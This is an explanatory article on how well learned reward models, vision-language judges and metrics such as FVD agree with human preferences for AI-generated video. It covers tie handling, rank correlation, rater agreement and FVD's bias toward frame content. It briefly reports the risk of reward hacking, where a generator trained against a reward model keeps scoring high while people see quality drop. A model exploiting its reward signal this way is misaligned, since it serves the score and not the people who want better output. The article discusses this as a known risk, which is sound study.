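# How well reward models and automatic metrics for generated video agree with human preference

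## Generated clips, human raters and automatic scores

A video generator is a model that makes a short clip from a text prompt, an image or another video. The quality of a clip depends on how people judge it, and collecting their judgments is slow. *WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) puts a full run of VBench, a widely used benchmark, at 6,230 clips per generator. At five seconds a clip, one person would need nearly nine hours to watch them all once. Developers therefore rely on automatic scores, some produced by fixed formulas and others by models trained on human choices. They use these scores to rank generators, pick clips and train the next generator, all of which works only to the extent that the scores agree with human judgments.

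### From noise to a clip

Most current generators are diffusion models, which make a clip by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) and *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) describe the same three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A large neural network, now usually a transformer, removes the noise. A decoder turns the result into frames. The neural network works on a "latent", a compressed version of the video, because processing every pixel of every frame would take far too much computation.

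*Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes generation as repeated noise removal, starting from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the network takes in the current latent and the encoded prompt, estimates the noise and subtracts some of it. It uses the same weights every time, and the last step leaves a clean latent for the decoder. Developers train the network on real videos to which they have added noise. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called rectified flow, in which the noisy video is x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1, where x_0 is the real video, x_1 is noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the direction x_1 − x_0, and generation follows that direction backwards from noise to video.

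The starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a different clip each time. The prompt "A dog runs along a beach" doesn't specify the breed, the light or the camera angle. The noise helps determine these details, and it also affects quality. *Does Semantic Noise Initialization Transfer from Images to Videos?* (2026) describes text-to-video diffusion as sensitive to the random seed, the number that fixes the noise. No seed works well for every prompt. In an experiment in *Model Already Knows the Best Noise* (2025), a seed that had done badly on one prompt lowered the consistency scores of a second prompt and raised those of a third. Professional video makers deal with this by generating far more clips than they need. For one commercial, according to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*, the agency Genre.ai made 300 to 400 clips to get 15 usable ones.

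### How people judge clips

Researchers most often collect human preferences by showing a rater two clips for the same prompt and asking which is better. Each answer gives a preference pair, meaning two clips with a label for the winner or for a tie. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 89 papers on video generation published since 2016 and found that 44 relied on automatic scores alone. Of the papers that used human raters, nearly 70% had them compare clips, and 17 had them score each clip separately on a 3-point or 5-point scale.

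Comparing two clips is easier than scoring one on a scale. A rater who gives a clip 3 out of 5 needs a standard for what a 3 is, and raters' standards differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect more noise and disagreement from scales. Scales are also coarse. When Liu and colleagues had the same annotators both score and compare clips, the annotators could still see a difference between two clips they had scored the same.

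Side-by-side comparisons don't show how good either clip is in absolute terms. If two generators both turn a shop sign into gibberish, the rater marks a tie and the failure isn't recorded. For this reason, *AVGen-Bench* (2026) uses side-by-side choices for speech quality and overall fit to the prompt, but a three-point scale (good, OK, poor) for written text.

The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. In *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026), 17 people compared motion in clips from an ordinary generator with motion in clips from a version trained on videos selected to improve motion. They preferred the new version in 74.1% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 13.6%, and called the remaining 12.3% ties. The new version's win rate is 84.5% if ties are excluded and about 80% if each side gets half a point for a tie, as in *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023).

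A clip can be beautiful and move badly, so many studies ask about several qualities separately. Liu and colleagues collected 108,000 clips from 12 generators, arranged them in 182,000 pairs, and had annotators mark "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" three times for each pair:

- Visual quality covers whatever a viewer could judge without movement, such as sharpness, detail and whether the image makes sense.
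- Motion quality covers continuity from frame to frame, obedience to physical laws, and whether the clip moves clearly at all.
- Text alignment covers the subject, action, setting, style and camera work that the prompt asked for.

Three annotators judged each sample, and a further reviewer settled their disagreements.

Averaging scores for aesthetics and motion can hide large differences between them. ByteDance's evaluation in *Seedance 2.0* (2026), which combines blind expert review with automated checks, includes the company's older generator, Seedance 1.5. On a scale of 1 to 5, about 97% of that generator's text-to-video clips scored at least 3 for aesthetics, but only about 47% did for motion.

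Papers use the names of these qualities differently. Liu and colleagues include stability between frames in "motion quality". Zhang and colleagues put consistency and flicker under a separate question on "temporal quality", and use "motion quality" for whether movement is natural, smooth and sufficient. A score that agrees with one group's motion labels may therefore not agree with the other's. Questions about consistency can also mislead, because a clip in which nothing moves is perfectly consistent. For this reason, raters in *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (2025) first said whether the clip contained any motion, and answered the questions on consistency only if it did.

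### Four kinds of automatic score

The oldest approach still in use measures the distance between a set of real videos and a set of generated ones. The standard example is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A pretrained network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and a formula compares the statistics of the two sets. A small distance means that the generated clips, as a group, resemble the real ones. FVD does not score individual clips, and it involves no human judgement of them.

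Huang and colleagues objected that a single score doesn't show what a generator does well and badly. Their VBench splits quality into 16 dimensions and measures each with its own tool, on about 100 prompts written for that dimension. To measure flicker, it takes scenes that should be still and computes the mean absolute difference between frames, so a wall whose brightness keeps changing scores worse than a steady one. Like FVD, VBench is an automatic metric, meaning that it scores clips by a fixed procedure that isn't trained on human judgements of generated clips. Its image quality measure does use a network trained on smartphone photographs, and its aesthetic measure uses a predictor of how beautiful people find an image, but neither network was trained on people's opinions of generated video.

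Learned reward models are trained on such opinions. VideoReward, which Liu and colleagues trained on their 182,000 pairs, starts from a small model that processes images and text. It takes in the prompt and two frames per second of a clip, and outputs a score for each of the three qualities that the annotators judged. Training adjusts the model until the clips that people chose tend to get the higher scores.

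A developer can skip that training by using a vision-language judge, a general model for images and text that is prompted to grade clips. Inbasekar and colleagues give Google's Gemini 3 Flash frames from each clip and ten questions per quality, written for the particular prompt, and the model answers each question with a grade from 1 to 5. For composition, the model gets 32 frames spread over the whole clip. For flicker, it gets about 12, taken close together from the first two seconds, so a defect that first appears in the fourth second cannot affect the flicker grade, however capable the judge is.

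### The Bradley-Terry model

Choices between pairs have to become numbers before anyone can train a reward model or print a leaderboard. The usual tool for both is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each competitor a single hidden strength r and sets

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose clip A has a reward of r = 1.5 and clip B has r = 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the gap. A reward of 1.5 is therefore meaningful only relative to other clips' rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy that comes from comparisons, not an absolute measuring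 device.

To train a reward model, developers use the formula to fit the model's scores to people's choices. The model scores both clips in a pair, and the penalty is −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser). If the clip that people chose scores 1 higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the penalty is 1.31. Training reduces the total penalty over many thousands of pairs by making small changes to the model's weights. The plain formula doesn't allow for ties, so both Liu and colleagues and *Reward Lightning* (2026) use an extension that does.

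Leaderboards rank whole generators. Arena, a public site, shows visitors two clips from unnamed generators and records which one they prefer. Its text-to-video table of May 12 listed 39 generators, based on 420,893 votes (Arena, 2026). Such sites usually report each generator's strength on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of D points means a winning chance of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). In April 2026 Seedance 2.0 led Arena's text-to-video table by 79 points, which corresponds to winning about 61% of votes against the runner-up. The 29-point lead on the image-to-video table corresponds to about 54%.

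Ratings, like rewards, have an arbitrary zero point. Inbasekar and colleagues centre theirs on 1500, while Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes another leaderboard, fixes one version of the generator Kling 3.0 at 1000, so a rating from one leaderboard can't be meaningfully compared with a rating from the other. The voters also differ, because Artificial Analysis counts only evaluators it has screened, requires them to play each clip for at least eight seconds, and discards sessions that fail its hidden checks.

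A reward model and a leaderboard use the same formula, but the leaderboard fits one strength for each generator, so a new generator has none until people vote on its clips. A reward model computes a strength from the clip itself. It can therefore score clips that no person has seen, which makes it both useful and risky.

Both inherit the strong assumption that one number per competitor, its strength, explains every choice. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. But real raters may pick A over B for its sharpness, B over C for its movement, and C over A because it follows the prompt, a cycle that no set of strengths can reproduce.

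### Three uses, three kinds of agreement

Developers put these scores to three uses, and each use needs a different kind of agreement with people.

Developers rank generators by averaging a score over many clips, so they need system-level agreement, meaning that the averages put the generators in the same order as people would. A score can achieve this even if it often misjudges individual clips. Suppose people prefer generator A's clip to generator B's on 70% of prompts, and the score agrees with people on only 65% of pairs, with its mistakes falling at random. The score then favours A on 56% of prompts (0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35), which over 500 prompts is enough to put A first more than 99% of the time. But if the mistakes favour B enough to outweigh A's lead, for example because B's clips are smoother and the score overrates smoothness, adding prompts makes the score more likely to rank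 B first.

Choosing the best of several clips is harder. The candidates usually come from one generator and one prompt and differ only in the starting noise, so a score's ability to distinguish generators by style doesn't help. The user needs clip-level agreement, meaning agreement about individual clips or pairs. The score in the example above would pick the wrong clip in 35% of pairs, and averaging would not correct those errors. FVD can't be used at all because it doesn't score individual clips. A single bad clip with an inflated score also does more harm than it would in an average, because the user keeps only the top-scoring clip.

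The third use is to train generators. Liu and colleagues had VideoReward label which of two clips was better, and then trained a generator towards the winners. In *Seedance 1.0* (2025), the developers used three reward models, for basic soundness, motion and aesthetics, and adjusted the generator directly to maximise their combined scores. Training is the hardest use for a reward model because the clips change as the generator learns. The reward model has to keep agreeing with people about clips unlike any in its training data, while training steadily pushes the generator towards whatever the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward could keep giving high scores while people saw a marked drop in quality, a failure known as reward hacking. The Seedance developers alternated between improving the generator and updating the reward models over several rounds, and found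 this more stable than changing the reward model continuously.

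## What counts as agreement with people

Researchers measure a score's agreement with people in three main ways. Pair accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the score favours the clip that people picked. Rank correlation compares the score's ranking of a set of clips with their ranking by average human rating. Many papers also apply rank correlation to whole generators, comparing how often people prefer each generator with how well it scores. A score can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another, and its pair accuracy also depends on how the researchers treat ties.

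### Pair accuracy and ties

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of clips and call 20 of them ties. In 60 of the other 80 pairs, a score is higher for the clip that people preferred. If the researchers leave out the ties, the score's accuracy is 60/80, or 75%. If they count all 100 pairs, its accuracy is 60%. A score with several decimal places is almost never the same for two clips, so it gets all 20 ties wrong.

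Counting ties lowers the agreement figure without making the score any worse, because it also lowers the results for guessing and for always favouring the preferred clip. Guessing between the two clips gets 50% without ties and 40% with them. Always favouring the preferred clip gets 100% without ties and 80% with them. Under both rules, the score in the example is halfway between guessing and the best result it could get.

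Researchers can also let a score predict ties by treating two clips as tied when their scores differ by less than a set margin. Suppose the margin turns 22 of the 100 pairs into predicted ties, and people also rated 12 of those pairs as ties. Those 12 now count as correct, but 6 of the other 10 had been correct and now count as wrong. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66% (60 − 6 + 12 = 66 correct pairs), although no clip's score has changed. Choosing the margin on the test pairs inflates the result further.

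Some studies don't allow ties. If people had to choose a winner in the 20 tied pairs and did so at random, the score would match them on about 10 of those pairs, for an accuracy of about 70%. The same score on the same clips can therefore have an accuracy of 60%, 66%, 70% or 75%, depending on how ties are treated, and figures from two papers are comparable only if both treated ties the same way.

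The number of ties depends on the raters as well as the clips. Inbasekar and colleagues gave their raters no tie button. Raters had to call one clip "much", "clearly" or "slightly" better, and were told to choose "slightly" when they saw no difference. About 30% of all votes were "slightly better", but the share ranged from 17% to 44% between raters. Raters would probably have used a tie button just as unevenly.

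Ties do carry information, because two generators that often tie are probably close in quality. Zhang and colleagues keep this information by fitting votes with the Rao-Kupper model, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each generator a positive strength p and adds one number, θ, for how readily raters call a tie:

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + θ·p_B).

The chance of a tie is 1 minus the two chances of winning. With θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with p = e^r. With θ = 1.5, two equally strong generators each win 40% of comparisons and tie in the other 20%.

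### Rank correlation

The usual rank correlation is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. If people and a score rank six generators alike except for two neighbours that swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Kendall's tau is an alternative that works with pairs of items. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. For the same swap it gives (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87, so a reader has to check which coefficient a paper uses before comparing its results with another's.

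At clip level, researchers have several people rate each clip, average the ratings, and correlate the averages with the automatic scores. If the clips come from generators of very different quality, the correlation can be high even when the scores don't separate better clips from worse ones by the same generator. Suppose raters give every one of generator A's 50 clips a higher average than any of generator B's 50. A metric that detects only which generator made a clip, perhaps from its typical sharpness, and scores all of A's clips 1 and all of B's 0 has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

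At system level, the items ranked are generators. Rao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *No Corners Cut*, study generators that must switch to a new prompt mid-video. For each of 11 qualities, a vision-language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the video. The researchers correlated the generators' scores with how often people preferred each generator in a blind study of 30 cases. The correlations averaged 0.87 and ran from 0.78 for physical plausibility to 0.93 for whether the old action comes to a proper end. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MSBench*, also report a correlation of 0.87 for their benchmark's ranking of 14 generators on videos with several shots. In a ranking of 14, a correlation of 0.87 still allows a typical error of about two places per generator.

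Studies often compare metrics with a human win ratio, the share of a generator's comparisons that it wins with human raters. Zhang and colleagues object that a win ratio depends on the opponents. To save labour in their own study, they skipped comparisons whose outcome seemed predictable, which cut the average number of pairs per rater from 2,000 to 1,068 and left the ranking of generators unchanged. Most of the skipped pairs involved Gen2, the strongest of the five generators. The other four therefore met Gen2 less often, and their win ratios would have risen without any improvement in their clips. Strengths fitted with a model such as Rao-Kupper avoid this problem because they take the opponents into account.

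### Ranking generators correctly while picking the wrong clips

Suppose people prefer generator A's clip on 60% of prompts and generator B's on the other 40%. A score that is always higher for A's clip ranks the two generators correctly, so its system-level agreement is perfect. But it matches people's preference on only 60% of pairs, so its clip-level agreement is just 10 points better than chance.

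Inbasekar and colleagues published results at both levels in May 2026, for the same judge and the same clips. They gave 50 prompts to six generators and took one clip per prompt from each, which made 300 clips and 750 pairs. Seven raters cast 2,696 votes without knowing which generator had made which clip. The website put the clips on the left or right at random and locked the voting buttons for the first ten seconds. Three of the raters, one of them a co-author of the paper, each judged all 750 pairs and together cast 83% of the votes.

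The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, answered its ten questions on each of up to 16 qualities, which gave 47,160 grades. For each prompt, the clip with the higher average grade won the pair. The researchers fitted one Bradley-Terry model to the human votes and another to the wins based on the judge's grades. They also ran Gemini a second time on the same clips and questions, and tried Gemma 4, a model with downloadable weights, as the judge.

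| Generator | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash, second run | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1614 | 1652 | 1640 | 1613 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 1572 | 1628 | 1596 | 1613 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 1518 | 1509 | 1520 | 1462 |
| LTX-2 | 1479 | 1504 | 1439 | 1484 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 1462 | 1433 | 1468 | 1477 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1355 | 1274 | 1337 | 1351 |
| Spearman correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

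In the main run, Gemini ranked the six generators in the same order as people did. Six generators have 720 possible orders, so a judge that ranked them at random would match people one time in 720. The match rules out random guessing, but that is a low bar. The generators fall into three groups, with Veo and Kling clearly at the top, three others close together in the middle, and the small Wan 2.1 clearly at the bottom. A judge that could recognise only these groups, and guessed the order within them, would still match the full human ranking one time in 12.

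Inbasekar and colleagues therefore treat the result as agreement on the groups, not on each generator's exact rank. Their second run supports this, since LTX-2 and HunyuanVideo swapped places. With Gemma 4, the order changed within both groups, but no generator moved between them. The groups also stayed the same when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the clips for 20 of the prompts, although its grades were about a point lower on the five-point scale. VBench's automatic metrics reached a correlation of only 0.60 on the same clips.

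The human ratings are less certain than their margins of error, about ±20 points, suggest. Those margins come from resampling the votes, but several votes on the same two clips don't show how the generators would do on other prompts. For the judge's ratings, the researchers resampled the prompts instead and got margins of roughly ±50 to ±70. Resampling the prompts for the human ratings would widen their margins too, perhaps by enough to leave the 54-point gap between Kling and Wan 2.2 uncertain.

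The researchers used the judge's scores on the 16 qualities to predict which clip a person would choose in each vote. They fitted a weight for each quality to 1,653 votes on 30 of the prompts, giving "much better" votes more influence. The weighted sum correctly predicted 62.6% of the 1,043 votes on the other 20 prompts. A summary score that used the same weights, with a small penalty for inconsistent grades, ranked all six generators in the same order as people did on those 20 prompts.

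The human ratings give a baseline for the judge's 62.6% agreement with votes. Veo's 259-point lead over Wan 2.1 means that raters preferred its clip about 82% of the time, while its 42-point lead over Kling means about 56%. Averaged over all 15 pairings of generators, always choosing the clip from the higher-rated generator, without watching either clip, would match about 65% of votes. This estimate is slightly high because the ratings come from all the votes, including those in the test, and a gap of two or three points could easily be chance when the test covers only 300 pairs. Still, these results don't show that the judge's scores predict votes better than knowing which generator made each clip. The scores are good enough for a leaderboard, but there is little reason to trust them for choosing between several clips from one generator, which the study didn't test.

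### How far raters' disagreement limits accuracy

No score can match every vote when raters disagree with each other. In Inbasekar and colleagues' study, two raters who judged the same pair of clips picked the same one 66.9% of the time on average. Two raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the study also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.273, on a scale where 0 means raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree.

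A simple model turns this agreement into a limit on accuracy. Assume that each pair has a clip that raters in general prefer, and that every vote goes to this clip with probability q. Two raters agree if both votes go to the preferred clip or both go to the other one, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.669,

which gives q ≈ 0.79. A score that always picked the generally preferred clip would therefore match about 79% of individual votes. The remaining 21% are noise that no score could predict.

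After correcting for the raters' errors, the judge's 62.6% agreement implies that it finds the generally preferred clip on about 72% of pairs. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the raters' errors, so that s, the share of pairs on which it finds that clip, satisfies 0.79·s + 0.21·(1 − s) = 0.626. The same correction raises the score for the rule of always choosing the higher-rated generator from 65% to about 76%, so the judge still does worse than that rule.

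The model makes three assumptions that may not hold for real raters. One is that all pairs are equally hard. If raters always agreed on a third of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still agree about 67% of the time. But the best possible score would then match only 67% of their votes, because it would match all the votes on the easy third and half of those on the other pairs. Any mix of easy and hard pairs with the same overall agreement puts the limit between 67% and 79%. The raters in this study called some clips "much better" and others only "slightly better", so the pairs surely differed in difficulty, and 79% is best read as an upper bound.

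Another assumption is that raters make their mistakes independently. The voting page showed a short summary of each prompt, and raters saw the full text only if they hovered over the summary. Two raters who didn't read the full text would both overlook the same missing detail and agree on the wrong clip. A score could then reach the limit partly by reproducing their mistake.

The model also assumes that raters share a general preference. One rater, the co-author, went through all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time, far above the 66.9% agreement between different raters. By the same formula, about 95% of this rater's votes followed a stable personal preference. If other raters are as consistent, most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste or in how people understand the instructions, rather than from carelessness. A score fitted to one person could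 then predict that person's votes much more than 79% of the time, but a single score for everybody could not. But the evidence is thin because it comes from one expert, who may have remembered some of the clips.

The limit also depends on whether the test uses single votes or majorities. If q is 0.79 and raters' errors are independent, the majority of three raters picks the generally preferred clip 89% of the time, and the majority of five does so 93% of the time. The same reward model will therefore look more accurate against majority labels than against single votes. Dropping the pairs on which raters split also makes the model look more accurate, since it removes the hardest cases.

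Disagreement harms rankings of generators much less, because random errors in votes, like those in scores, average out over many pairs. But it shrinks the gaps between generators, which may explain why the human ratings in the table span 259 points and Gemini's span 378. Each human vote includes one person's random error, whereas Gemini's choice in each pair is based on an average of up to 160 grades per clip. Gemini's wider gaps don't necessarily mean that it rates the differences in quality as larger.

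### Whose preference, and for what

How much raters agree depends partly on what researchers tell them. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared five people from their own laboratory who had only a short definition of each question with five who first studied detailed guidance and worked examples. Both groups compared clips from five video generators. For motion quality, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.164 within the untrained group and 0.321 within the trained group. For how well a clip matched its prompt, it was 0.145 and 0.236, respectively.

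The researchers also compared both groups with trained crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On motion quality, the untrained group barely agreed with the crowd workers (alpha of 0.088), while the trained group agreed with them about as well as its own members agreed with each other (0.338). The trained group also ranked the generators in the same order as the crowd workers, which the untrained group did not.

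Their survey of earlier papers had found only eight that trained their own recruits with instructions or examples, and only two that used agreement between raters as a quality check. Some of the disagreement that older studies attributed to taste may therefore have come from vague questions. But training also tells raters how to judge. The guidance told them, for example, to judge a clip's match with its prompt by the types and numbers of objects and by visual style. Higher agreement afterwards shows that people can apply the same guidelines, not that ordinary viewers who never read them would prefer the same clips. Even after training, no alpha within the laboratory group exceeded 0.34, and the one for overall preference was 0.284, close to the 0.273 in Inbasekar and colleagues' study two years later.

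Inbasekar and colleagues told their raters to judge how faithfully a clip followed its prompt, "not visual polish", and to put the main action ahead of the characters and the background. Their instructions included an example with two clips of a basketball player spinning and dunking. In the first, the movement was smooth, but the player passed through the rim. Raters were to choose the second, which flickered slightly but showed a proper dunk. Raters asked only which clip they liked better might well have chosen differently on some pairs.

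The instructions probably also shaped the formula that the researchers fitted to the votes. Faithfulness to the prompt received by far the largest weight, 0.264 out of a total of 1. Five of the 16 qualities received no weight, including the amount of movement and how natural human figures looked. The researchers warn against reading much into individual weights. The weights also can't show how much viewers care about polish, because the voters had to ignore it. A developer of a tool for making advertisements, whose customers may care a great deal about polish, would need votes from people who were free to consider it.

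In *CultureScore*, Rani, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked raters to judge only whether generated clips show a culture's people, settings and gestures correctly, for example whether an Indian greeting appears as a namaste or a handshake. There were 45 raters, five in each of nine countries, and all were both residents and nationals of their country. Each rater watched three sets of three clips, one clip per generator, and ranked them by cultural accuracy, with instructions to disregard visual quality and sound.

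The raters placed Veo 3.1 Fast first, with an average rank of 1.66, followed by Wan 2.2 at 1.94 and LTX-2 at 2.39. VideoScore is a reward model from 2024 that rates visual quality, consistency, movement, match with the prompt and factual plausibility. It gave LTX-2 the highest score, 3.36, followed by Veo at 2.78 and Wan at 2.72. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.50. Rani and colleagues conclude that general quality scores can mislead people who choose a generator for its cultural accuracy.

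That correlation is based on only three generators. Three items have six possible orders, and half of these give a correlation of −0.50 or lower, so a score that ranked the generators at random would do at least this badly half the time. The human ranking is fairly reliable, with 135 rankings of each generator, but more raters can't make up for having so few generators. The researchers call the coefficient "descriptive only". Their own metric, in which a vision-language model answers questions about the people, setting and behaviour in each clip, also has a correlation of −0.50 with the raters' order. Its averages over the full set of prompts put Wan first (56.8%), LTX-2 second (51.4%) and Veo last (51.0%), although Veo's average comes from only about a tenth of the prompts.

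A separate set of correlations with the raters' judgements gives weaker but more informative evidence. VideoScore's correlation was −0.14 (p = 0.28), which is compatible with no relation. UnifiedReward, another learned reward model, reached +0.22 (p = 0.08) although it saw only one frame of each clip. The only result below the usual threshold of 0.05 was for the behaviour questions in Rani and colleagues' own metric, at +0.25 (p = 0.045). They tested six correlations, and if all six measures were unrelated to the raters' judgements and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below the threshold would be about one in four. The study gives good reason not to use VideoScore to measure cultural accuracy, which it wasn't trained to do, but it doesn't establish that VideoScore gives higher scores to videos that people find culturally wrong.

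## Distances between sets of real and generated videos

Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues designed the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) to reflect picture quality, movement and variety in a single number (*Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, 2018). Later studies found that FVD responds much more to how individual frames look than to how they follow one another.

### From clips to a distance

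The calculation starts with I3D, a network trained to name the action in a video. Its training data, Kinetics-400, consists of YouTube clips of people, sorted into 400 actions. For each real or generated clip, I3D outputs 400 numbers, one per action, and the rest of the calculation uses these "features" in place of the clip. The real clips form one set of points in a 400-dimensional space, and the generated clips form another.

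The next step fits a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to each cloud. A Gaussian has a mean μ, which is the centre of the cloud, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance is

FVD = ||μ₁ − μ₂||² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first term grows as the centres move apart, and the second grows as the spreads differ. Lower values are better, and two identical Gaussians have a distance of 0.

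With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If real clips have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated clips have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A generator that repeated one clip with a value of 5 would match the real mean but have a standard deviation of 0, giving a distance of 4. FVD therefore penalises a lack of variety, which a score for individual clips can't detect.

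A visible flaw affects the distance only if it changes the features, however bad it looks to a viewer. Suppose a generator matches the real clips exactly on the one feature used so far, but the brightness of its clips jumps from frame to frame. The distance is 0, the same as for a perfect generator. If a second, unrelated feature measures these jumps, with a mean of 0 for real clips, 3 for generated ones and the same spread for both, the distance rises to 9.

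### One clip, a prompt or a small sample

FVD can't be computed for a single clip, because one data point has no spread. It also ignores prompts. A generator that made a cat for every dog prompt and a dog for every cat prompt could produce the same set of clips, and so get the same FVD, as one that got every prompt right.

A covariance matrix for 400 features has 80,200 distinct entries, all of which must be estimated from the clips. Small samples make these estimates less accurate, and the errors increase the distance. Unterthiner and colleagues drew two random sets of clips from the same dataset and still got an FVD above 0. The value varied little between repeated draws of the same size, so they advise comparing generators only on equal numbers of clips.

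Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond FVD*, measured how many clips FVD needs to settle within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips. FVD needed 4,350 clips from UCF-101, a dataset of human actions, and 4,700 from Something-Something-v2, in which people handle everyday objects. The true requirement may be higher, since the value at 5,000 may not have settled either. Many studies use far fewer clips. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), on generating car crashes, computed FVD from 200 clips of its own, fewer than the number of I3D features.

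FVD values from different papers are rarely comparable, even when the sample sizes are equal. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) warns that small implementation differences, even in image compression settings, can change the result. *Taming Video Models for 3D and 4D Generation via Zero-Shot Camera Control* (2025) uses 1,024 features from an earlier layer of I3D instead of the usual 400, but still calls the result FVD.

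### Agreement with raters in 2018

Unterthiner and colleagues tested FVD on generators that continued short videos of a robot arm pushing objects. They chose ten versions with evenly spaced FVD values, showed raters two clips from different versions, and asked which looked better. Raters preferred the version with the lower FVD in 71.9% of comparisons. SSIM and PSNR, two older measures that compare clips with real footage frame by frame, matched the raters' choices 61.8% and 54.1% of the time. Pairs of raters agreed 83.3% of the time.

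A further 1,800 comparisons varied the gap in FVD between the two versions. When the gap was below 50 points, FVD's agreement with raters was close to chance. This threshold applies to those generators and that dataset, but small differences in FVD need similar caution elsewhere.

### Content bias

By 2024, several papers had reported cases in which FVD contradicted what people saw. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, measured how much FVD favours the content of frames over motion. They took real clips from six datasets and made two damaged copies of each set. In one copy, every frame of a clip had the same distortion, either a blur or a local stretching. In the other, they drew new distortion settings for each frame, so the picture flickered or wobbled. Individual frames were about equally bad in both copies, and FID, the still-image version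 of the distance, differed by about 1% at most. Any large difference in FVD therefore had to come from how the frames followed one another.

With blur, the flickering copy's FVD was 4% higher than the steady copy's on videos of faces and 36% higher on time-lapse videos of the sky, with the other datasets in between. With stretching, it was 51% to 124% higher. FVD responds to flicker, but weakly. When Ge and colleagues replaced I3D with a version of VideoMAE-v2, a newer video network, the increases were 206% to 473% for blur and 252% to 808% for stretching. They didn't have people rate how much worse the flickering copies looked, so the test can't show which network is closer to viewers' judgments.

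In their best-known example, the frames of the flickering clips are slightly less distorted than those of the steady clips. The steady set has an FVD of 317.10 and the flickering set 310.52, so the set with the obvious flicker gets the better (lower) score. The gap of about 7 points is small and could be a tie, but a metric that agreed with viewers would favor the steady set.

In a harsher test, Ge and colleagues removed all motion from generated clips by repeating each clip's first frame 16 times. They then selected 2,048 of 16,384 frozen clips to make FVD as low as possible. For DIGAN, a generator trained on the sky videos, FVD was 157 for ordinary moving clips, 231 for randomly chosen frozen clips and 116 for the selected frozen clips, so the selected frozen clips scored better than the moving ones. With VideoMAE-v2 features, selection lowered the frozen clips' score only from 408 to 363,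 far above the 175 for moving clips.

This was the worst result among ten combinations of generator and dataset, and skies move slowly anyway. On human actions, DIGAN's selected frozen clips still had a much worse FVD than its moving ones (716 against 562). But selection cut the FVD of frozen clips by 32% to 55% in all ten cases, without adding any movement.

The bias also affected a comparison between real generators. One variant of StyleGAN-V produced 128-frame sky videos whose motion collapsed into repeated patterns. Its FVD was 173, better than the 191 of the normal version, whose videos moved naturally. With VideoMAE-v2 features, the variant scored worse, at 617 against 333.

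### Why an action-recognition network misses flicker

I3D was trained to label the action in each clip, and a single frame is often enough for that. "Playing saxophone" is the only Kinetics category with a saxophone in it, so a network can get the label right by detecting the instrument. The training doesn't require its features to capture how the musician moves. Features learned from clips of people may also describe other scenes poorly, such as a time-lapse of clouds.

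VideoMAE-v2 learned mainly from unlabelled videos, by reconstructing hidden parts of them. It is also larger than I3D and learned from more varied data, so Ge and colleagues tested which of these differences mattered. They compared two smaller networks of the same size, both trained on Kinetics-400. Varying the blur from frame to frame raised the distance on UCF-101 by 3.5% with the network trained on action labels and by 76% with the one trained to reconstruct hidden parts. The training task therefore mattered more than the network's size or the variety of its data.

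The training data also mattered. The most responsive version of VideoMAE-v2 was trained further on Something-Something-v2, where clips look alike and differ mostly in movement. Its response to flicker, averaged over the six datasets, was more than three times that of a version trained further on Kinetics.

### Splitting the distance by direction

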